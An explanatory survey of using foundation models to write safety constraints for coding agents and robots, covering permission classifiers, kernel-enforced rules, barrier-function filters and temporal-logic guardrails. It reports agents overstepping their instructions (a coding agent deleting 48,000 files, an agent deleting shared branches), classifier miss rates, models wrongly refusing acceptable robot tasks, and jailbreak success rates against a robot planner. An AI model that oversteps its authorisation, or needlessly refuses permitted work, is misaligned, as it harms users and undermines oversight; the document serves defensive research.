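# Using foundation models to write the safety constraints for other models

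## What it means for one model to write another's safety rules

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers adapt to many tasks. Language models are the best-known kind. Engineers have begun to use foundation models to write safety constraints for other AI systems. A constraint may be a limit on where a robot arm can move, a logical formula that a robot's plan must satisfy, a list of rules in ordinary English, or a policy on which tools a software agent (a language model that can run commands, edit files or send messages) may call. When a model writes the constraints instead of an engineer, the system's safety depends partly on how well the model writes them.

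### Four roles

The generator is the model that writes the constraints. The constrained model is the model or agent whose actions they limit. The enforcer applies the constraints to each action the constrained model proposes, and may be an ordinary program, a controller or another model. The human reviewer reads the constraints before they take effect, though some designs have no reviewer.

Suppose a firm has a coding agent tidy up a software project, and a manager gives it one instruction: the agent must not delete customer data. No program can apply this instruction directly, because it doesn't identify the data. A language model, acting as generator, searches the project, finds the records in a folder named "customers", and writes a rule that blocks any delete command aimed at that folder. Researchers call this step grounding. It ties the words of a rule to particular files, objects or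 places. A reviewer reads the rule, remembers that last year's records are in a folder named "archive", and adds that folder to the rule. A small program then checks every delete command against the rule. It lets the agent remove a temporary file, but if the agent tries to empty "customers" to save disk space, the program blocks the command and returns a message explaining why.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes rules and the operating system's kernel enforces them. One example rule, "no-delete-data", is based on an instruction from a public Cloudflare project. It stops an agent from deleting anything under one data folder, because that folder is the live storage itself. The agent can also write further rules for itself while it works, so the same model can write rules and be bound by them. Zheng and colleagues therefore separate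 rules by when they load. The agent cannot change rules that load before it starts, and it may add restrictions but never loosen the ones it inherited. Zheng and colleagues claim a safety guarantee only for the inherited rules.

Grounding can go wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. In September 2026, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* relayed a developer's account, from a since-deleted Reddit post, of losing 48,218 files to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent was rebuilding a test environment, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. It treated junctions, which are pointers to folders elsewhere, as ordinary folders, so its deletions went through them into live files. A rule confining deletions to the test folder might not have helped. A path that runs through a junction still begins with the test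 folder's name, so an enforcer that compared only the text of each path would have allowed these commands.

### Rules in advance and judgements on the spot

In a different design, there is no rule about the "customers" folder, and a model decides whether to allow each action the agent proposes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that works largely this way. A classifier running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, and checks each risky command against about twenty general prohibitions and what the user seems to have authorised. In one incident Anthropic logged, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of work in a code project), and the agent moved to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A rule written a month earlier could hardly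 settle which branches to delete, because that depends on what this user wanted that day.

The classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17 percent of the real actions in which the agent had overstepped, though that sample was small, with only 52 actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix this, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

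A written constraint is easier to repair because it exists before the agent does anything. People can read it, try it on made-up deletions and reuse it for the next agent. In a test by Zheng and colleagues, rules written by Claude Opus 4.6 detected 77.2 percent of 114 recorded violations by coding agents. The researchers then gave Opus the evidence on each missed case and one chance to revise the rules, and detection rose to 94.7 percent. Because they retested the rules on the same cases they had shown Opus, the gain indicates how readily the rules can be repaired, but not how well the revised rules would detect new violations.

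The two designs can work together. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans, instead of asking users to approve each action. Permission rules that users write still run before auto mode's classifier, except rules broad enough to let any code through (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

### What enforces the rule

For robots and other machines with moving parts, the enforcer can be a mathematical controller. A safety filter, for example, is a controller that changes a commanded robot motion as little as possible to keep the robot within a safe set. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey designs in which a language model acts as a slow supervisor, revising goals and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a fast control loop keeps the machine stable from one millisecond to the next. They write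 the settings that the model supplies as

θ = θ\* + δ,

where θ\* is the ideal setting and δ is the model's error. If the controller's output never changes by more than L times the change in its settings, then the command to the machine is off by at most L‖δ‖. A limit on the model's error thus becomes a limit on the disturbance, and control engineers have long known how to analyse a stable system under a limited disturbance.

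This approach gives engineers the prospect of a proof, but the proof depends on a bound for δ that somebody must supply. Du and Chan offer the argument as a template, not a theorem, and call the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem. A controller is also restricted to quantities such as distance, speed and force. It can very reliably hold a robot arm 20 centimetres from a hot stove, even if the right distance is 50.

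An ordinary program can enforce the many rules that concern events rather than motion. In *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule names a trigger, a condition to check and a response. For example, before the agent runs code, a rule can check whether the command is destructive and, if so, stop it or ask the user. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses one language model to translate an agent's instructions and an organisation's policy documents into Cedar, a formal language for permissions. A critic in the same loop checks the drafts, and an engine outside the agent applies the result. For robot plans, researchers use linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "never enter region 2".

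A program gives the same answer every time, usually within milliseconds. It also resists prompt injection, which is text that someone plants in data to make an agent that reads it follow their instructions. The program doesn't interpret prose, so the planted text has no effect on it, provided the text didn't first reach the model that wrote the program.

A program can check only what someone can state exactly. Zheng and colleagues collected 1,361 policies from the instruction files of 64 popular software projects. About 17 percent concerned matters such as reasoning or communication style, which a program cannot test because they leave no trace in the operating system. Even an exact rule must be checked where violations are visible. In the same study, a language model that judged each tool call and a program that matched patterns in those calls each detected between 34 and 40 percent of violations,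 about half the rate of ActPlane. Both did badly when the agent put the forbidden step inside a script, because the call that started the script looked harmless. ActPlane's checks run in the operating system, where the script's effects appear. The language model was Qwen3.6-27B, which is fairly small, and a stronger one might have done better on the calls it could inspect.

When the enforcer is another model that reads text, nobody has to translate the rules into a formal language or define words like "fragile" and "confidential" formally, and a person can change the policy by editing a sentence. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents a guard model that takes between 1 and 100 rules and a record of an agent's actions, then identifies the rules the agent broke. Its 4-billion-parameter version was right in 89.30 percent of cases on one test but only 71.82 percent on another, which makes it a weak barrier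 on its own.

Some systems have no separate enforcer, and the constrained models simply read the rules. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had a manager agent and eight coding agents build a program to identify hospital patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases the team's program caught was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a lone agent's program. A safety specification that the manager wrote and shared with the coders helped only modestly and unevenly. The reliable remedy was to add a safety lead, a coder who was responsible for making the finished system safe and could change any file.

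### From hand-written rules to generated ones

In early systems, people wrote the rules and models applied them. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant trained at Anthropic on a "constitution" of about ten principles in plain English. A model criticised its own answers using a principle and rewrote them, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten answers. Then a model compared pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices replaced human ratings of harmfulness in a further round of training. The principles shaped the assistant's habits, but nothing checked each answer against them once the assistant was in use. Bai and colleagues wanted supervision that could keep pace with more capable systems and that people could understand. Anyone can read ten principles, whereas the usual method relied on tens of thousands of human labels that nobody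 could summarise. They admitted to choosing the principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

Google DeepMind applied the idea to robots. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a fleet of more than 20 robots in office buildings. A language model proposed tasks for the robots, and a second prompt to a language model filtered them. Both prompts contained a "robot constitution" that the researchers had written by hand. It began with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, altered so that self-protection outranked obedience, because people kept asking for things that could damage the robots. Under the practical rules that followed, a robot was not allowed to attempt tasks involving living things, touch sharp or electrical objects, lift anything heavier than a book, or try work that needed two arms. Ahn and colleagues warned that a prompt does not guarantee obedience, and they also kept force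 limits, stop buttons and human supervisors.

A short list of this sort omits many everyday constraints, such as keeping soft toys off hot stoves and not giving peanuts to a guest with a nut allergy. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call such constraints "hard to exhaustively enumerate" and fault AutoRT's constitution for covering too few of the rare cases. Whether an action is appropriate also depends on context, since picking up a chainsaw suits a demolition robot working on a wooden structure but not a robot butler clearing the dinner table. To address these problems, the researchers had models generate a constitution from images and hospital injury reports.

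In software, too, many rules depend on context. Zheng and colleagues found that 73.6 percent of the policies an enforcer could check depended on facts about the project or the current task, such as which command runs the tests. Somebody has to look those facts up for every project, and a model can do it cheaply. In 34 minutes, GPT-5.5 turned 607 policies into rules that compiled, though a rule that compiles isn't necessarily correct. Each rule cost under 3 cents, compared with the researchers' estimate of $11 for one written by an American software engineer.

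Researchers disagree about whether humans still need to be involved. *Sapien* (2026), which describes a system that writes a new policy for each user request, concludes that current models can give strong protection "without humans writing or auditing policies". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that a policy from an unvalidated model call is not guaranteed to be correct, however strictly a program enforces it. A correct policy would have to agree with the original wording on every decision in every situation, and nobody can check that directly while the wording is ambiguous. Both positions can be true, because a generator may do well across a large set of tasks without being guaranteed to write a correct policy for the next one.

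### Omission, overreach, precision and recall

Suppose that the project in the invented example needs ten rules and the generator writes eight. Seven are correct. The eighth forbids deleting temporary files, which is an overreach, meaning a constraint that forbids something harmless. The three missing rules are omissions. A rule that is too weak is also an omission, such as a ban on deleting customer records that leaves out the archive folder.

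Precision is the share of generated constraints that are correct, here 7 of 8, or 87.5 percent. Recall is the share of needed constraints that the generator produced, here 7 of 10, or 70 percent. Neither figure is enough alone. A generator that wrote only one correct rule would have perfect precision but 10 percent recall, while one that banned every action would prevent all harm but make the agent useless. Low recall is more worrying because an omission can go unnoticed until the files are gone, whereas an overreach stops the agent's work and somebody complains. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in rules that o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, wrote for robot-like agents, measuring 95.56 percent precision but 70.96 percent recall.

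Researchers often count actions instead of rules, so their results depend on the enforcer as well as the rule writer. In a sample of 259 tasks from AutoRT, 31 were unsuitable. The filter rejected 17 of those, a recall of 55 percent, and human operators turned down the other 14. The filter also rejected 28 acceptable tasks, so its precision was only 38 percent, although Ahn and colleagues preferred too many rejections to too few. Because a model was interpreting the constitution, these totals don't show whether an error came from a bad rule or from a misreading of a good one. The source of an error is easier to find when a program enforces the rules. ActPlane wrongly stepped in on 18 harmless recordings, and Zheng and colleagues traced 17 of these mistakes to rules that the generator had written too broadly.

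## Limits on robot motion generated from what a model sees

A robot arm that carries a cup of water over a laptop can spill the water and ruin the laptop. Ordinary collision avoidance permits this motion because the space above the laptop is empty. An engineer could forbid that space by hand, but would have to do so again for every desk and every object the arm might hold. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to choose the forbidden regions and a safety filter to keep the arm out of them.

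### From a laptop to a forbidden region

The system first builds a map from 50 to 200 images of the scene, each with a depth reading for every pixel. One model cuts the images into objects, and the software uses the depth readings to turn each object into a cloud of points in three-dimensional space. It then merges the clouds from different views and gives each object the best-fitting name from a list of indoor categories.

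GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, then acts as the generator. Its input is text that gives a short description of the scene, the object in the robot's grip, and the name of one other object. For a cup of water and a laptop, it answers that holding the cup above the laptop is unsafe, that the arm should be cautious near the laptop, and that the gripper should not rotate freely. If the robot is holding a dry sponge instead, it may pass over the laptop and rotate the sponge freely. The system queries GPT-4o several times about each spatial relation, such as "above", and takes the majority answer.

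"Above the laptop" still has to become a shape. The software copies the laptop's point cloud, lifts the copy out of the robot's reach and fits a smooth closed surface around both, which produces a column standing on the laptop. It can fit the keyboard and the screen separately, so that the column doesn't take in too much empty space. The surface is a superquadric, a family of shapes that runs from ellipsoids to boxes with slightly rounded corners:

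g(x) = ((τ₁/a₁)^(2/ε₂) + (τ₂/a₂)^(2/ε₂))^(ε₂/ε₁) + (τ₃/a₃)^(2/ε₁)

Here x is the position of the gripper, and τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃ are its coordinates measured from the centre of the column along the column's own axes. a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the column's half-widths, and ε₁ and ε₂ control how square it is. When both are 1, the shape is an ellipsoid, and as they shrink towards 0 it approaches a box. g is below 1 inside the column, 1 on its surface and above 1 outside. Brunke and colleagues prepared similar shapes for 12 relations, including "under" and "around".

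### The barrier condition

Subtracting 1 gives h(x) = g(x) − 1, which is non-negative exactly where the gripper may be. A function used in this way is a control barrier function. The robot stays safe as long as h never drops below zero, but a filter that waited for h to reach zero might find the arm moving too fast to stop. The barrier condition therefore limits how quickly h may fall:

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

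Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes as the robot moves. The engineer chooses the function α, which must be zero when h is zero and increase with h. Suppose, for simplicity, that h is the distance in centimetres between the gripper and the column, and that α(h) = 2h per second. The gripper may then approach at up to 20 centimetres per second when it is 10 centimetres away, at up to 2 centimetres per second when it is 1 centimetre away, and not at all when it is at the surface. It may always move away. The condition implies that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−2t), where t is the time in seconds, so a gripper that starts outside the column stays outside.

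GPT-4o's answer about caution changes α. In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues replaced α(h) = h² with α(h) = h²/4, so the arm could approach the boundary only a quarter as fast at any given point.

The commands come from a person with a joystick-like interface or from a learned controller. About 45 times a second, the filter takes the commanded joint speeds, v, and looks for the nearest safe ones, u:

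minimise ‖u − v‖² + w·R(q, u)

subject to ḣᵢ(q, u) ≥ −αᵢ(hᵢ(q)) for every constraint i

The vector q holds the arm's seven joint angles. The first term, ‖u − v‖², is the squared difference between the speeds the filter sends and the speeds the operator asked for. The constraints cover the regions derived from GPT-4o's answers, collisions with the surroundings, collisions of the arm with itself, and joint limits. At any given moment each ḣᵢ is a linear function of u, so this is a quadratic program, which standard software solves in milliseconds.

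R penalizes tilting through two terms, one that grows as the gripper turns away from its orientation at pick-up and one that grows with the speed of turning. The weights w are zero when the gripper may rotate freely and positive when it holds a cup of water, so tilting the cup is penalized but not forbidden. Brunke and colleagues used a penalty because a strict constraint could leave the solver with no permissible motion. In their test, the median rotation speed was about 75 percent lower when the robot held a cup of water than when it held a sponge. The barrier condition can guarantee that the gripper stays out of the column above the laptop, but there is no guarantee that the cup stays upright as the gripper moves around it.

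### Whether the constraints were the right ones

To test how well GPT-4o generates constraints, Brunke and colleagues wrote a benchmark of just over 50 correct ones. With a single prompt for all the constraints, precision was 29 percent and recall was 78 percent. With a separate prompt for each pair of objects, precision rose to 60 percent and recall to 99 percent. Recall matters more than precision for safety, but at 60 percent precision, unnecessary constraints could close off much of a robot's workspace on a crowded desk. In a small user study, though, the filter didn't slow people down. They moved a bottle 132 times an hour with it and 120 times without it.

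Recall in a new kitchen could be lower than 99 percent, because the researchers adjusted the prompt until it reached the accuracy they wanted on the validation set and report no score on a fresh set of constraints. The benchmark gives no way to estimate how much lower.

The best-known result comes from tests on the real arm, which a person steered through eight combinations of scene and held object, five times each, for 40 trajectories. With a cup of water near a laptop and books, the arm broke some constraint in 59 percent of time steps without a filter, and in 42 percent with a filter that only prevented collisions. With the full filter, the figure was 0 percent in all 40 trajectories.

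Brunke and colleagues counted these violations against the constraints that the system itself had generated. If GPT-4o had omitted the constraint against holding water above a laptop, the arm could have carried the cup over the keyboard and the count would still have been zero. The result is good evidence that the enforcer works on physical hardware. The evidence for the generator is the benchmark of 50 constraints, and the prompt was fitted to that benchmark.

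Newer models do better, though their performance depends heavily on how they must answer. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave vision-language models, which take both images and text, a picture of the scene and the robot's task. The model could refuse a task that no careful route would make safe, such as heating a metal cup in a microwave. Otherwise it named pairs of objects and the relation to avoid, such as the cup passing above the laptop. The researchers compared free-form answers with answers in which the model had to call one of a fixed set of functions. All figures are percentages.

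| Model | Hazards missed, free-form | Hazards missed, fixed functions | Tasks wrongly refused, free-form | Tasks wrongly refused, fixed functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.0 | 7.5 | 79.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9 | 60.3 | 25.6 | 9.3 |
| Gemini ER 2 | 13.2 | 41.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0 | 23.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7 | 23.6 | 10.9 | 0.8 |
| GPT-6 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
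| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.3 | 10.8 | 0.0 | 1.6 |

The functions greatly improved the results of GPT-4o, which had refused most of the tasks it should have accepted. Their effect on the strongest models was mixed. Claude Fable 5.1 missed more hazards with them, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 77.6 to 89.5, so it must have reported far fewer hazards that didn't exist. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly refused fewer tasks with them but missed far more hazards, and its F1 score fell from 99.3 to 86.6. These figures come from a preliminary experiment for choosing a model, and small differences between them probably mean little. The researchers picked GPT-4o for their robot, partly because GPT-6 cost more than four times as much.

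Giving GPT-4o an image of the scene also helped. When it used the functions with only a written description, it wrongly refused 54 of 183 acceptable tasks, but with the image it refused none. In simulation, the robot then brought the cup to the laptop without entering the hazardous region in 60 percent of runs, compared with 10 percent for plain obstacle avoidance.

### Naming an obstacle for a vision-language-action model

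A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot actions, often fails to avoid obstacles. It learns by imitating demonstrations, and if nothing stood in the demonstrator's way, it hasn't learned to go around a milk carton in its path. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts a filter named AEGIS between the robot and one such model, π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence.

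In AEGIS, the vision-language model GLM-4.5V receives the instruction and an image, and outputs only the name of the object most likely to obstruct the arm, preferably from a list prepared in advance. This output cannot include conditions such as "above" or "slowly". A detector finds the named object in the image, and two depth cameras supply its 3D points. The software discards the 20 percent of points farthest from the centre, keeps the largest remaining cluster and wraps it in the smallest ellipsoid that contains it. A second ellipsoid, of fixed size, surrounds the gripper.

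AEGIS uses the gap between the two ellipsoids as h. It measures this gap as the distance from a plane touching the gripper's ellipsoid to the obstacle's ellipsoid. If this distance is positive for at least one such plane, the ellipsoids can't overlap. The filter rotates the plane to find a large gap, then solves for the action nearest to the one π0.5 proposed, with α(h) = 10h. These calculations add about a third of a millisecond to each step, and π0.5 needs no retraining.

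Hu and colleagues also built a benchmark, SafeLIBERO, by adding everyday obstacles to 16 simulated tasks. Each task has two versions, one with the obstacle near the target object and one with it blocking the path. Each version has 50 random layouts, which makes 1,600 episodes in total. They ran the episodes twice, once with the gripper able only to change position and once with the full action space, which also lets it rotate.

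When the gripper could only change position, AEGIS raised the share of episodes without a collision from 18.7 to 77.9 percent and the task success rate from 50.9 to 68.1 percent. In the full action space, the collision-free share rose from 17.1 to 68.9 percent and task success from 57.8 to 67.5 percent. Task success improved partly because, without AEGIS, the arm tended to knock over obstacles, which could then hide the object the robot was meant to pick up.

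The paper proves that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the robot starts in a safe position, the vision-language model assesses the danger correctly, the software filters the point cloud precisely, and the ellipsoids completely enclose the real obstacle and the real gripper. In the full action space, 31 percent of episodes still had a collision. Hu and colleagues attribute this mainly to perception errors: GLM-4.5V named the wrong object, the detector put it in the wrong place, or the clean-up removed too many points and made the ellipsoid too small. Sometimes another part of the arm hit the obstacle, which the theorem doesn't cover.

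None of these collisions contradicts the theorem, because in each case an assumption failed or the contact was outside the theorem's scope. However, the assumption that the ellipsoid encloses the obstacle looks fragile, because the program always discards the outermost fifth of an object's points and will sometimes cut off a part that sticks out.

### When the filter pushes the robot somewhere unfamiliar

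AEGIS improved task success on average but lowered it on SafeLIBERO's long tasks, which have two parts each, when the robot used the full action space. In that setting, the share of collision-free episodes on the long tasks rose from 16.5 to 59.8 percent, but success fell from 54.3 to 46.3 percent. When the gripper could only change position, success on the same tasks rose from 35.8 to 43.8 percent, so the loss isn't inevitable.

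Hu and colleagues observed that the robot sometimes avoided the obstacle and then failed to finish the task. π0.5 had learned what to do in the positions its demonstrators passed through. When the filter lifts the gripper over a carton, the next camera image may show the table from a height that rarely occurred in training. π0.5's proposed action there is less reliable and may lead to a position even less like those in training. The filter does not return the robot to familiar positions, because it only keeps the action close to the proposed one and h above zero.

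*Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) offers an explanation for why long tasks suffer most. A barrier filter can block a dangerous motion but cannot find a better route, and it has to intervene separately in each half of a long task, so the disruptions add up. The paper instead has a coding agent plan a route around the obstacles before the arm moves.

A real-robot experiment isolates the effect more clearly than the benchmark does. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 on two tasks, putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer, with an obstacle on the direct path in every run. They ran each arrangement 20 times. Without a filter, the arm collided in every run but still completed the sponge task in 30 percent of runs and the drawer task in 45 percent. With a filter built on the AEGIS design, the arm never collided, but success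 fell to 5 percent on both tasks.

They then kept the filter and the total number of demonstrations the same but had the demonstrators vary their paths, curving or swinging to the left or right even though nothing blocked the way. After training on these demonstrations, π0.5 completed the sponge task safely in 65 percent of runs and the drawer task in 75 percent. Training on demonstrations of people steering around real obstacles raised those rates to 75 and 90 percent. Because only the demonstrations changed, their variety probably caused the gain.

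The size of the problem depends on which model is constrained. With GR00T N1.5, another vision-language-action model, the filter left the success rate on the sponge task roughly unchanged (35 percent before and 40 after) but cut it on the drawer task from 70 to 40 percent. Training π0.5 on the varied paths did not make the filter unnecessary. When Huang and colleagues removed the filter, the trained model avoided the obstacle in 80 percent of sponge runs with familiar obstacles, but in only half of those with unfamiliar ones.

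This weakens one of the main attractions of AEGIS, that engineers can attach it to an existing model without retraining. The robot will hit fewer things, but it may need new demonstrations, which people have to collect by hand, to also complete its tasks.

### Limits that people give in words

AEGIS gives people no way to add their own constraints. A nurse may want a delivery robot to be quiet around a patient's bed, which no model could reliably infer from an image. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) presents a filter for wheeled robots that accepts such instructions while the robot is running. GPT-4o translates each instruction into a short form that a person can easily check, with fixed fields for the type of constraint, the object, the distance to keep, and limits on speed and turning. A perception system finds the object and tracks it on a map.

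The filter can't use a barrier function prepared in advance, because the next instruction may concern speed instead of distance. It simulates possible futures and scores the robot's current position x₀:

V = max over u₀, …, u_(H−1) of (min over k of l(x_k))

Each u is a control command, H is the number of steps the filter looks ahead, and x_k is the robot's predicted state after k steps. The function l gives the safety margin in that state. For "be extra careful near stairs", the margin is positive if the robot is either far enough from the stairs or moving slowly enough. The inner minimum is the lowest margin in one possible future, and the outer maximum is the highest of these values across all possible futures. The robot follows its ordinary command if that command leads to a future with enough margin, and otherwise the filter takes over.

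In simulated homes and gardens, the robot respected the instruction in 93 to 100 percent of trials, depending on the kind of instruction. It reached its goal less often, in 92 percent of trials for instructions such as not going beneath a table and 60 percent for vague ones such as "fruits can fall from the trees", where it often ran out of time. The simulated sensors were perfect, which inflates these numbers. Because the filter samples a limited number of futures over a short period, Feng and colleagues give no formal guarantee that a safe state will always lead to another one.

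GPT-4o filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked the user to clarify in the other 8, so it never produced a wrong constraint without asking. The test was small, with 12 instructions tried five times each.

In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) removed the form and the map. They trained a single neural network that takes the camera images, a sentence such as "avoid the wine bottle" and a proposed action. The network estimates how close the robot would come to breaking the rule if it took that action and then behaved as safely as it could. If the estimated margin is too small, the filter looks for a similar action with a larger one. Adding a rule requires only a new sentence, with no shape to construct.

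So far, the filter has prevented some collisions but made the robot much worse at its tasks. In a task where the robot had to move a block past forbidden objects, the filter reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 76 to 46 percent, while success fell from 100 to 40 percent. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84 to 72 percent, and the robot cleaned 6 percent of the dirt instead of 62. The filter did best at making the robot pick up coloured blocks in a stated order, which it got right in 80 percent of episodes with three blocks. But the robot built the whole stack in only 52 percent, mostly because the filter had moved the gripper into a pose from which the ordinary controller couldn't grasp the block. That controller was a hand-written program, so models that learn by imitation aren't the only controllers that have trouble with unfamiliar positions.

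The network did learn something about language. In a separate test of the block-moving task, it let the robot touch an object the sentence hadn't mentioned in 74 percent of runs and failed to stop it hitting the forbidden object in 26 percent. The distinction was much weaker for objects that had not appeared in training, at 60 and 52 percent. Tabbara and colleagues offer no safety guarantee. Their filter also took about 220 milliseconds per decision, when the robot needed one every 50 milliseconds. The simulator could be paused during this delay, but a real arm could not.

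Training such a network requires examples labelled by whether a rule has been broken, and Tabbara and colleagues derived these labels from exact distances in the simulator. They had hoped that a vision-language model could supply labels for rules that are harder to measure. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 was the most accurate overall of the eleven models they tried, and it recognised 56.4 percent of violations in still images. GPT-5.5 recognised 52.8 percent. A network trained on those labels would learn to treat many violations as safe.

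Another approach, in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), uses the constrained model's own attention to guide the filter.

### Covering more of the arm

AEGIS protects only the space around the gripper, so the forearm can still sweep a glass off the table when the glass is far from the gripper. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) keeps most of the AEGIS design but covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids. Each ellipsoid adds a barrier condition to the same quadratic program. This design still does not protect the space around the elbow and upper arm.

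They tested the change on the 1,600 episodes of SafeLIBERO, with Qwen3-VL naming the obstacle. Guarding only the gripper left collisions in 31.31 percent of episodes, and guarding the wrist and forearm too reduced this to 25.19 percent. When they ran the original AEGIS code, also with Qwen3-VL, the robot collided in 30.75 percent of episodes, almost exactly the rate Hu and colleagues had reported. Task success fell from 65.62 to 61.62 percent with the wider coverage, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

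Agarwal and Raghunathan also dealt with obstacles that move. AEGIS fits its ellipsoid once, at the start, so the ellipsoid stays in place if the obstacle later moves. The new filter tracks the obstacle in the camera image and moves the ellipsoid with it. Across six kinds of obstacle motion, including standing still, it reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 65.62 percent without a filter to 27.27 percent. The share in which the robot finished its task without a collision rose from 29.35 to 50.43 percent. The test is strict, since an obstacle that shifts by more than a millimetre counts as a collision. In a test on a small physical arm, a person carried the obstacle across the arm's path, and the arm touched it in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

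Even when the filter had the obstacle's exact shape and motion, the arm still collided in 18.43 percent of episodes in the condition where the obstacle travelled farthest, compared with 22.44 percent when the filter relied on cameras. The barrier guarantee applies to a fixed obstacle and continuous control, but the real filter acts in steps and only approximates how each part of the arm will move. Sometimes the quadratic program has no solution, and the system then carries out the original, unfiltered command, which leaves the arm unprotected when it has run out of safe options.

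The average collision rate was 22.44 percent whether the detector received Qwen3-VL's name for the obstacle or a corrected description. But in 6 of 624 episodes, Qwen3-VL gave the same plausible but incorrect phrase, and the filter guarded the wrong object.

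## Temporal-logic rules generated for robot plans

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express rules about order, such as putting the salmon in the freezer before picking up the pie. A barrier function can keep a gripper out of the space above a laptop, but it can't express a rule about order. An LTL formula describes a sequence of moments, so software can check a robot's plan against it before the robot moves.

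### How to read a formula

LTL starts from simple statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is at street 5". The signs ¬, ∧ and → mean "not", "and" and "if … then". Other operators refer to time. G means "at every moment from now on", F means "now or at some later moment", and X means "at the next moment". The formula p U q means that q becomes true at some point and p holds until then.

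Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, give the example of a user who tells a robot to visit street 5 but never enter parking lot 2:

F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2

At some moment the robot is at street 5, and at no moment is it in the parking lot. The rule about the pie comes from Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*:

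¬grabbed(pie) U in(salmon, freezer)

The robot must not hold the pie until the salmon is in the freezer. Because the "until" operator, U, requires its second part to happen, a robot that leaves both foods alone also breaks this rule. To forbid only the wrong order, the rule would need the "weak until" operator, which drops that requirement.

Software can turn any LTL formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads a sequence one step at a time. The automaton for G ¬parking_lot_2 needs only two states. It starts in "allowed" and moves permanently to "violated" if the robot enters the parking lot.

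### From broad rules to formulas about one map

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) presents RoboGuard, which checks the plans a language model makes for a wheeled robot. The paper focuses mainly on jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model does something it would normally refuse. A jailbroken planner might produce a plan that parks the robot in front of an emergency exit.

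Before the robot starts work, its designer gives RoboGuard a few broad rules and a description of the robot's commands. The main experiments used three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. An automaton can't check these rules because they don't refer to particular places or objects. As the robot moves, its sensors build a map of the regions it can drive to and the objects, including people, that it can reach from each region. The generator, GPT-4o, receives the rules, the description of the commands and the map, then reasons through each rule step by step and writes formulas about the places and objects on the map.

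The planner also runs on GPT-4o, but the generator runs separately and never receives the user's request. Wording that misleads the planner therefore can't directly affect the model that writes the rules.

The simplest example in the paper has two regions and one command, "goto". A formula can then use only two statements, goto(region_1) and goto(region_2). Suppose that the map shows a person in region 2. From the rule against harming anyone, the generator might write:

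G ¬goto(region_2)

If the planner proposes driving to region 1, the automaton stays in its allowed state and the robot carries out the plan unchanged. If the planner proposes region 1 and then region 2, the second step violates the formula, so RoboGuard discards the whole plan, including the harmless first step, and returns the safety formula in its place. This formula only forbids something, so the robot can satisfy it by standing still. The published algorithm accepts or rejects each plan as a whole, although Ravichandran and colleagues describe their method as following the user's plan as far as safety allows.

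### How RoboGuard performed

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an exit, secretly watching someone and driving into a person. They worded each one as a request in ten ways and tried all 70 requests in a small indoor space, a large indoor space and an outdoor one, making 210 trials for each kind of attack. The trials all used simulated maps with regions and objects added or removed at random. The figures are the percentages of trials in which the attack succeeded.

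| Form of the request | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Stated plainly | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Placed inside a fixed misleading story | 82.3 | 0.9 |
| Rewritten by an automated attacker | 92.3 | 2.3 |
| Rewritten by an attacker who sees RoboGuard's verdicts | – | 2.5 |
| The same, with the map also visible | – | 2.9 |
| The same, with the formulas visible instead of the map | – | 3.8 |
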